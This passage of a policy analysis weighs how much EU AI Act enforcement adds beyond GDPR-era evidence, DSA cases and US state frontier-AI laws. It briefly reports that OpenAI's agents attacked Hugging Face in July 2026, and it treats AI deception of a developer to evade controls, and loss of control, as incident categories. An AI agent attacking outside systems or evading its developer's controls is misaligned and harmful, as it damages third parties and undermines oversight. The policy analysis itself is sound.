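The last row is the evidence of spillover. About 68,600 websites that apparently had no duty to comply still reduced their outside contacts, by slightly less than a third as much as European sites with European audiences did.

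Part of that reduction may have been legal caution. A company in Ohio could not easily tell in 2018 whether it was "targeting" Europeans, so it may have complied in case the law covered it. The study also acknowledges that it has no group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced, so its result would include the effects of anything else that happened in late May 2018. It checks one obvious alternative explanation, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, which broke that March. Contacts with Facebook's servers fell in most groups after the news, but fell much more when the GDPR took effect.

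A bigger problem for applying the result to AI is that the reductions came mostly from less popular websites. OpenAI and Google have more in common with the world's 1,000 most popular sites, for which the estimated spillover outside the law's reach is a slight increase, though the estimate is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

### What happened when no fines came

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the same change from a European visitor's perspective. They scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and counted vendors, the companies behind the outside domains.

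The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%. About three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, so most sites had waited until the last moment to act. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its earlier level. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports the same fall and recovery.

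The recovery looks like what the deterrence model predicts when companies learn that a penalty is unlikely. Regulators repeatedly criticised the industry but did not fine any website over its cookies until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked enough staff, money or technical resources.

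Vendor use was already growing before the GDPR, however, so it might have risen in late 2018 even under strict enforcement. Johnson and colleagues cite growth of 6% in the year before the deadline, which would mean about 3% over the 27 weeks they studied. The recovery from 12.4 vendors back to 14.5 was a 17% increase, so the earlier trend explains less than a fifth of it unless growth sped up for some other reason.

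Two details also suggest that enforcement mattered. Websites used 24% fewer advertising vendors a week after the deadline and still used 6% fewer in December, and advertising was the area regulators had scrutinised most closely. Among sites with mainly European visitors, those with visitors from countries with strict regulators made larger cuts at first, while those with visitors from more lenient countries rebounded more. But advertising had also fallen furthest, which may explain why it stayed lower. Sites with richer visitors made larger cuts too, so the apparent effect of strictness may partly reflect income.

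As websites' use of vendors recovered, their use of vendors that sell privacy compliance tools more than doubled. Many of the resulting consent notices made agreeing easier than refusing, and websites often contacted outside companies before visitors had agreed. This is close to compliance on paper only, because the notices remained after much of the reduction in data sharing had reversed.

But part of the effect lasted. Peukert and colleagues found that total outside contacts soon returned to their earlier trend, while contacts that set cookies stopped growing in the three groups the GDPR covers. Cookies are the clearest case of personal data because they identify a visitor's device, so a website would find it hard to argue that the law didn't apply to them. In the group outside the law's reach, cookies returned to their earlier level by October. The spillover was therefore smaller and shorter-lived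 than the direct effect.

Comparing developers' practices in July and September 2026 could mislead even if it shows a large change, because a developer may comply with the AI Act while it is unsure how strict the AI Office will be, then relax once it finds out. Researchers would have to measure the same practices again in 2027 and 2028 to see whether the change lasted. Last-minute compliance is less likely to recur with expensive practices, because securing computing clusters takes much longer than removing a vendor from a website, which can be done in an afternoon.

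The way the GDPR sets fines may also have affected how websites responded. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share or none. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the GDPR bases fines on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European customers risks a fine that is large relative to its European business. The AI Act also bases fines on worldwide turnover, which gives a developer with modest European sales a strong reason either to comply or to leave the European market.

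Both studies also found that Google gained market share among vendors. When a website used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and dropped one, it kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. Websites may have expected a large vendor to be better at compliance. European businesses that buy AI models could reason the same way, in which case enforcement would favour the largest developers whether or not their models were safer.

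### Privacy rights that stopped at the border

The spillover looks much weaker in the promises companies make to users. For *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. He was testing the cost-based version of the Brussels effect, in which American companies give Americans GDPR rights because treating them differently from Europeans would cost too much.

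Privacy policies changed a lot in May 2018, including those shown to Americans, but much of the new text gave rights only to Europeans. Pinterest, for example, showed everyone a list of options, such as having their data deleted, that were available only to users in the European Economic Area. Researchers using a program that only measures how much a document has changed would mistake this for a global improvement.

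Frankenreiter therefore used a hand-coded sample that included 150 American websites, checked against nine GDPR requirements. In October 2018, 52 of these sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for American users. Before the GDPR, almost none had met that many for either group.

Google and Facebook were exceptions and applied their new policies worldwide, but Amazon and WhatsApp did not. Among the 70 American sites that strengthened their policies, those with more visitors were more likely to give everyone the same rights. He estimates that an otherwise typical shopping site has about a 24% chance of doing so with 22 million monthly visits and a 40% chance with 113 million.

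If cost were the reason, one would expect the opposite, because a large company can more easily afford to maintain two systems. Sites with a larger share of European visitors were also no more likely to extend the rights. Frankenreiter suggests that the big companies wanted to reassure customers or persuade American politicians that no new law was needed. Dating and adult sites, whose users care a lot about privacy, were also much more likely to treat everyone alike.

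#### Why the two results differ

The studies of websites' outside contacts and of their privacy policies are compatible because they measure different things. A company can limit a right to delete data to some users by adding one sentence to its policy, but to limit a change in how a page is built, it must maintain two versions of the page. Frankenreiter makes this point and accepts that his method would miss changes in how pages are built.

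They also set different standards. Peukert and colleagues count any reduction. If one in ten websites not covered by the law had cut its outside contacts by 22% and the rest had changed nothing, the average would still have fallen by 2.2%. A company meets Frankenreiter's standard only if it gives Americans most of what the law gives Europeans.

For AI developers, the split between text and structure supports the prediction that evaluation and security will spread, while user notices and access rules may not. The results for large companies are more encouraging, since frontier developers are also prominent and worried about new laws. But a company can easily withdraw a worldwide policy that it adopted for its reputation. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let users ask it to erase their data, but the January 2019 version offered complete deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Facebook promised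 everyone control over facial recognition, but switched it on automatically for many Americans while Europeans had to opt in.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The clearest case of a European authority changing a frontier developer's product came three years before the AI Office had enforcement powers. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

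On 11 April, the authority set out what OpenAI had to do before the end of the month to get the order lifted. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The changes reached different groups of users:

| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Button for existing users to confirm their age | Italy |
| Form to object to the use of personal data in training | Europe |
| Fuller notice about how training uses personal data | Worldwide |
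| Setting to turn off chat history and keep those chats out of training | Worldwide |

OpenAI thus divided its response by region when that was easy. It introduced the worldwide setting on 25 April, during the negotiations, but it also had commercial reasons to do so, because businesses were reluctant to enter confidential information. The Italian order may only have made OpenAI introduce the setting sooner.

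OpenAI responded quickly partly because it did not have to retrain its model or withdraw it elsewhere. It told the authority that it could not yet change the model to correct false statements about people, and the authority accepted a procedure for erasing the statements instead.

Losing the market also worked much faster than a fine. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million only in December 2024, almost 21 months after the order. OpenAI said it would appeal and complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. Immediate Italian sales can therefore hardly explain the effort. OpenAI probably feared that other European authorities would copy the order, and several were already asking questions.

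### How the Commission has treated platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a better guide to how the Commission itself behaves. It requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Like the AI Act, its main duties are vague, and the Commission enforces it directly against a small group of mostly foreign companies. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

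| Case | Proceedings opened | First binding result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: verification marks, advertising archive and data for researchers | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| AliExpress: illegal products and other duties | 14 March 2024 | Binding commitments on part of the case, 18 June 2025 | 15 months |
| TikTok Lite: rewards for watching videos | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitment to withdraw the rewards, 5 August 2024 | 3.5 months |

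TikTok suspended its rewards in the EU two days after the case opened. The Commission had threatened to suspend them itself because it feared they would be addictive, particularly for children. The feature was new, and TikTok could easily do without it. X, by contrast, kept selling its verification marks throughout the two years before its fine. The marks were part of a paid subscription, and X's owner, Elon Musk, publicly opposed the Commission's case.

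A developer facing the AI Office could follow either pattern. It would probably give up a minor feature quickly, especially if the Commission threatened interim measures. If the Commission demanded a change to something central to its business, such as a long delay before each release, the developer could fight for years while still releasing models. If the case moved at the same pace as the one against X, proceedings opened in January 2027 would produce a decision around the end of 2028, several generations of models later.

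The Grok case shows how hard it is to attribute a company's response to one law, even when the response is quick. In early January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people and post them on X. X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it would stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. This restriction applied to all users. A separate block on generating such images applied only where they were illegal.

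The Commission opened its formal DSA investigation on 26 January, 12 days after that announcement. It had already ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, so the company knew a case was possible. But Britain's media regulator had opened its own investigation on 12 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so the DSA was only one source of the regulatory pressure on X.

### When one paper mill's fine deters the others

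In all these cases, companies either faced the regulator themselves or had to meet a deadline that applied to everyone. Enforcement against one company can also change how others behave. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured this effect among American pulp and paper mills. Each mill had a permit limiting its water pollution and regularly reported its discharges to the authorities.

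State regulators did much of the enforcement, so when one mill was fined, other mills in the state learned how strict their regulator was. Shimshack and Ward estimated that an additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. If 6 in 100 reports would otherwise have shown a violation (an invented figure), about 2 would after the fine. The effect on the other mills was almost as strong as on the fined mill.

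A study of only the fined mill would therefore have missed most of the benefit. The same could happen if the Commission fined OpenAI and researchers looked for changes only at OpenAI.

Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions such as warning letters, which seems to count against the AI Office's preference for dialogue. But most leading AI developers published their first training-data summaries around the time fines became possible, before the Commission had fined anyone. Warnings may work while companies are unsure how strict a regulator will be, then stop working once companies have seen it issue many warnings and few fines.

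### How far the results carry over

Each of the five bodies of evidence differs from frontier AI in its own way. The cost column refers to the changes that companies in each case were asked or chose to make.

| Evidence | Firms | Can outsiders see a breach? | Cost of compliance | Can it differ by region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites' use of vendors | Tens of thousands | Yes | Medium, because some sites lose advertising income | Yes, with some work |
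| Privacy policies | Hundreds | The text, but hardly the practice | Low | Easily |
| Italian order | One | Partly | Low | Easily |
| DSA cases | A few | Partly | Low for TikTok, higher for X | Usually |
| Pollution fines | Hundreds of mills | The regulator can, from reported figures | Medium to high | Yes, plant by plant |

The number of firms mainly affects how precise a result is. Nobody can estimate a 2% change from ten developers, so an effect as small as the GDPR spillover would be undetectable in frontier AI. But a small group helps the Commission because every developer will hear about a fine and study the reasons for it, so the finding about mills should carry over well in that respect.

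The result carries over less well to the AI Act because the mills had numerical limits. A manager who read about a neighbour's fine knew to keep discharges below the number in the permit. The AI Act demands "adequate" security and state-of-the-art evaluation. A fine for inadequate testing would frighten other developers, but they would know how to avoid one only if the Commission explained what adequate testing would have looked like. The two-thirds reduction is therefore more plausible for duties with clear deadlines, such as reporting a serious incident, than for duties judged on quality, such as risk assessment.

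The privacy policies are most comparable to published frameworks and other documents, which are easy to change and which outsiders can check. They give good reason to expect prompt changes in wording and to read the exceptions closely. The Italian order is a fair guide to what would happen if the Commission restricted a model over something the developer could fix with a form or a setting. We can infer little from it about a restriction that only retraining could lift, because OpenAI never had to choose between retraining and leaving.

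None of the five studies tested a practice that, like securing model weights, is expensive, hard for outsiders to see and impossible to limit to one region. The deterrence model predicts that developers would respond weakly to a duty to adopt such a practice unless the AI Office inspected them closely. The fading effect on websites is stronger evidence that developers might cut back on recurring expenses, such as outside testing, than that they might abandon security measures they have already paid for.

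## Legal comparison: what other jurisdictions would require anyway

If the Commission stopped enforcing the AI Act, frontier developers would still have to obey other laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will soon do much the same. Enforcing the AI Act adds little where these laws would make a developer adopt the same practice anyway.

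### Who must comply, and what a breach costs

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

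| Rules | Start | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
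| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Largely the same developers | $1 million, then $3 million | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 | Largely the same developers | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general |
| White House accord | September 2026 | The six companies that signed | None | None |
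| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Services for the public in mainland China | Can include suspension of the service | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |

The state laws cover fewer risks than the Code of Practice. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition leaves out harmful manipulation and, apparently, cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help, both of which the Code covers.

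The state penalties are also tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $180 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. California originally planned a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a bill analysis for the state legislature. New York's first bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final amounts are $1 million and $3 million, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

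The White House accord carries no penalty. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The six companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies scored 53% on average on the earlier White House commitments, which gives little reason to expect that all six will follow through.

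China's Interim Measures for generative AI services require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence public opinion. They apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China but hardly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not offer their models to the public in mainland China. The measures deal mostly with content and data, so they overlap little with the duties the EU imposes on developers regarding loss of control or the security of model weights.

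### The duties, practice by practice

New York's law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using one "core regulatory template". Comparing the EU with these states as a group is therefore reasonable.

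| Practice | EU (Act and Code) | The three states | What only the EU demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Written framework for the AI Office, with publication limited to summaries | Full framework on the company's website, with redactions | Coverage of manipulation, and forecasts of risk tiers |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Reports of many incidents without deaths or injuries |
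| External evaluation or audit | Outsiders test the model, with exceptions | Companies describe their use of outsiders, and Illinois adds a yearly audit | Outside testing of the model as the default |
| Reports to a regulator | Model Report for each model | Summaries of risks from internal use in California and Illinois | The full case for a model's safety |
| Regulator's access to the model | Yes, including weights | No | All of it |
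| Security | "Adequate" protection of the model and its infrastructure | Companies describe their protection of unreleased weights and must follow that description | A standard that the company doesn't set itself |
| Whistleblower protection | General EU directive | Specific protection in California and Illinois for staff who handle severe risks | Little for staff in the US |
| Power to remove a model | Yes | No | All of it |

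China can also suspend a service, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that the US government can interrupt a model's sales by other means. The EU's power is unusual because it comes from a law about systemic risk and applies to the frontier developers that sell in Europe.

The state laws require developers to disclose more to the public than the AI Act does. A developer in California must publish its whole framework, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and explain any material change within 30 days. The Code lets developers keep most of the document confidential.

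California's SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework, whereas a signatory that departs from a measure in the Code has not necessarily broken the AI Act. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, so it can avoid a penalty in California by promising less. If it sends the same document to the AI Office, the Office also gets a less ambitious framework.

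#### Incidents that only the EU would hear about

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when only the EU and California had reporting duties in force. California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, and a third category requires catastrophic harm.

The July attack caused no known deaths or injuries. California would therefore probably have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and had materially increased catastrophic risk. The Code's categories include serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to property, which fit the attack much better, provided the Act covers models under test. Both jurisdictions require companies to report incidents, but the EU's requirement may be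 the only one that applies to this kind of incident.

California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but the AI Act may not cover models that stay inside the company.

#### What Illinois will audit

The Illinois audit is the closest any state comes to the Code's external evaluation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a step from self-disclosure to independent verification, and says parts of the AI Act also rely on self-disclosure.

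The EU and Illinois verify different things, however. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework and the bill's other transparency duties. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, but doesn't have to test the model. A developer whose framework calls for one week of testing can pass the audit by testing for one week, even if the test was poor.

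The state sees less than the auditor because the developer may redact the report it sends to the state. The bill also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed, rather than removal of the model.

### When either law would be enough

Because the laws overlap, the effect of one depends on whether the others exist. Suppose a developer would not write a safety framework voluntarily, but would write one if either the EU or California required it. If California already required one, the EU requirement would not change whether the developer wrote it.

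| Laws in force | Does the developer have a framework? |
|---|---|
| EU and California | Yes |
| EU only | Yes |
| California only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

The framework's existence is overdetermined because the EU and California laws are each sufficient for it. A researcher who removes only one law will therefore find no effect, even though together the laws are the reason the framework exists. If both were repealed in turn, the framework would disappear with the second repeal, and the law repealed second would seem to be the only one that mattered.

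One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages the difference each law makes over the possible orders. The EU's law makes no difference in the first order and all the difference in the second, so it gets half the credit. If New York's law would also be enough by itself, there are six orders. The EU's law is removed last in two of them, so its share falls to a third. Once Illinois requires a framework in 2028, the share falls to a quarter.

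The EU's share depends on how one counts the laws. A federal statute would probably override all three state laws at once. If they would all survive or all be overridden, it makes more sense to count them as one, which brings the EU's share back up to half. The average also gives equal weight to every order in which the laws could disappear. If there is an 80% chance that the state laws would disappear before the EU's, one could give the EU 80% of the credit.

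The method can also hide cases where EU penalties change a developer's decision only in combination with other losses. Suppose longer outside testing costs $50 million, and a developer that skips it can expect to lose $36 million from EU penalties and $20 million from American lawsuits and lost customers. Neither loss alone would justify the testing, but together they total $56 million, so the developer runs the tests.

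| | EU pressure removed | American pressure removed | Both removed | EU's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (either is enough) | Stays | Stays | Disappears | Half |
| Longer testing (both are needed) | Stops | Stops | Stops | Half |

The EU gets half the credit in both rows, but ending EU enforcement would stop the testing and leave the framework in place. A government deciding whether to keep enforcing should therefore consider what would happen if it stopped, given the laws that remain. The averaged share is more useful for describing who contributed to the present situation.

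OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before either law required them. If they would have kept them without a legal requirement, neither law is the reason the frameworks exist, and at most the laws affected their details.

State penalties are also small, which limits how much of the EU's enforcement they could make redundant. A framework costs little to write and its absence is easy to notice, so a $1 million penalty, bad publicity and a general wish to obey the law are probably enough to get developers to write one. Avoiding a fine of that size would not justify spending $50 million on testing. State laws could still encourage such testing by affecting developers' reputations or providing evidence for lawsuits, but they are unlikely to replace the EU's threat of a much larger fine.

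### How the laws reinforce one another

A developer that has written a document for one law can adapt it cheaply for another. Anthropic, for example, wrote its compliance framework for California and "other regulatory requirements". Suppose a risk assessment costs $2 million to prepare for the EU and another $200,000 to adapt for New York. A little pressure from New York would then be enough to get a good assessment, but without the EU duty, that pressure would have to be strong enough to make the developer spend the full $2 million.

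Evidence of a breach in one jurisdiction can also support enforcement in another. SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. A developer might claim in its public report that outsiders tested a model for six weeks, and the AI Office might find that they had six days. If the Commission published that finding, California's attorney general could use it without having access to the model. Similarly, an Illinois audit report that described serious lapses would give the AI Office a reason to send a request for information.

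The authorities can't share everything, though. California's law lists the bodies to which the attorney general may send incident reports, and all of them are American. Its whistleblower rules protect disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues. An engineer in San Francisco who contacted the AI Office would have to rely on other laws for protection.

None of the states accepts compliance with the AI Act as compliance with its own law. California and Illinois let companies meet some of their requirements by following certain federal standards, and Davis Polk describes a similar arrangement for incident reports in New York. The laws therefore reinforce one another mostly because companies reuse work done for one law to comply with another.

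### Whether Congress will override the states

US federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law, and California's SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing them, the AI Act would become the only major legal reason for having a framework, rather than one of several.

EU enforcement has some value even for duties that are redundant today, because the states could lose their laws. If the chance of that is 20%, and the developer would then drop ten practices unless the EU required them, EU enforcement would preserve two practices on average. The state laws are also a backup for the AI Act, since they would remain if American pressure led the EU to weaken it.

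The contest over state AI laws has gone on for more than a year. In autumn 2025, Congress was again discussing a moratorium on them, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). That December, Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act only days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so opponents need a federal statute or a valid federal rule that overrides the law, or a victory in court.

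The states have made their laws more alike. In her memorandum on the first version of New York's RAISE Act, Governor Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act into line with California's law. MultiState (2025) suggested that such coordination could help the laws withstand pre-emption. It also weakens the complaint that companies face 50 different sets of rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) called the California, New York and Illinois laws "essentially a national framework", even without federal action.

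The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul first signed required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the amendments that aligned the act with California's SB 53 removed that requirement.

The Democrats' victory in the November elections probably made Congress less likely to ban state AI laws without replacing them, especially since surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times indicate that voters' concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the victory. Trump can still veto bills, so the new Congress may also struggle to pass a strict federal law. If it did pass one that replaced the state laws, the EU's duties would again overlap with American ones, and a single national regulator, which might have larger fines and more experts, would enforce the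 American ones.

### Whether the EU shaped the American laws

If the AI Act helped cause California's law, the EU deserves some credit even for practices that California now requires on its own. Repealing the Act today would not undo that influence, so the influence matters only when comparing the present with a world where the Act never existed.

There is some direct evidence that the EU AI Act influenced California's SB 53. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the state legislature, says the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". SB 1047 was an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the working group was a panel of experts he then appointed. The panel's report, quoted in the analysis, cited the AI Act as a law that lets regulators change which models it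 covers.

The sentence about inspiration refers only to this flexibility in scope. Even on scope, California set a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. DLA Piper points out that it matches the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded. The final law also dropped the attorney general's power to update the definitions and instead has a state department recommend changes to the legislature.

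The bill's supporters mostly credited American sources. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Scott Wiener's office, presents SB 53 as enacting the working group's recommendations, and Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, gave the same account of the July 2025 amendments. The chronology supports them, although they also had a political reason to say this, because a Californian bill looks better as the idea of the governor's own experts than as coming from Brussels. SB 1047 already contained safety protocols, audits and whistleblower protection in 2024, before the Code's first draft. The version of SB 53 that the committee analysed dates from 8 July 2025, two days before the final Code appeared.

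The similarities probably owe more to a common source, the safety frameworks that developers had already published. California's legislature found that publishing these frameworks was already an industry best practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The Code's drafters could also draw on those frameworks. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently suggested the $100 million revenue threshold it was adding to the bill. The final law raised that threshold to $500 million. If both governments turned the same companies' practices into law, the laws would be similar even if neither had influenced the other.

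New York and Illinois followed California's approach much more closely than the EU's. The AI Act could still have helped indirectly, by making frontier regulation seem normal or by giving legislators an answer to the claim that companies could not comply. The drafting history neither confirms nor rules this out.

#### Few imitators elsewhere

Outside the United States, the Act has spread less than its supporters hoped. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled. Peru has passed laws that resemble the Act but may lack the oversight to enforce them. South Korea adopted the EU's language of risk and transparency but caps fines at about €21,000. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland preferred lighter approaches.

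Bologa relays several reasons other governments might not copy the Act. It combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way even EU lawyers find hard to follow. It moved ahead of international negotiations, and it makes companies pay for compliance before they can sell their products. These objections apply best to the rules for high-risk uses. A government could copy the much shorter chapter on general-purpose models without the rest. Bologa doesn't discuss the American state laws, which resemble that chapter most.

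She also expected that one prominent AI failure could lead governments to adopt the European model. The incidents of summer 2026 test this prediction. Illinois's law is not early evidence for it, because the governor signed the law before the Hugging Face attack. According to Uuk, the EU is now pursuing the global agreement it hopes for through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* is more optimistic. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The analysis covers companies, not governments, and the article doesn't give the total number that mention the Act. Companies based outside the EU may also mention it only because they have to comply with it in Europe.

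### Unique, shared or redundant

What EU law adds to other jurisdictions' requirements in December 2026 varies by safety practice, and it would change if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them. The conclusions below concern the legal duties of large developers covered by both EU and California law.

| Practice | EU's contribution now | If the state laws fell |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Redundant for its existence, unique for some of its contents | Unique, but with less publication |
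| Incident reporting | Shared for the worst incidents, unique for many others | Unique |
| External evaluation | Unique for tests of the model | Unchanged, but without the Illinois audit |
| Reports to a regulator | Unique for Model Reports, absent for most internal use | Unique, with internal use mostly uncovered |
| Regulator's access to the model | Unique | Unchanged |
| Security | Shared, with a stricter standard in the EU | Unique |
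| Whistleblower protection | Redundant for most staff in the US | Still small for staff in the US |
| Power to remove a model | Unique among the frontier safety laws compared here | Unchanged |

The companies promised an external auditor in the accord. If they keep that promise, EU enforcement could add less to their evaluation practices, but nobody can compel them to keep it.

The EU's contribution is clearest in two enforcement powers, which let it access a model and remove it. Before August 2026, the AI Act's duties overlapped with California's in many places, and regulators in both jurisdictions had to rely largely on what developers chose to disclose. Since then, the Commission has been able to check a developer's claims against the model itself. It had not done so by early December, so the EU's contribution here is still only the threat that it will.
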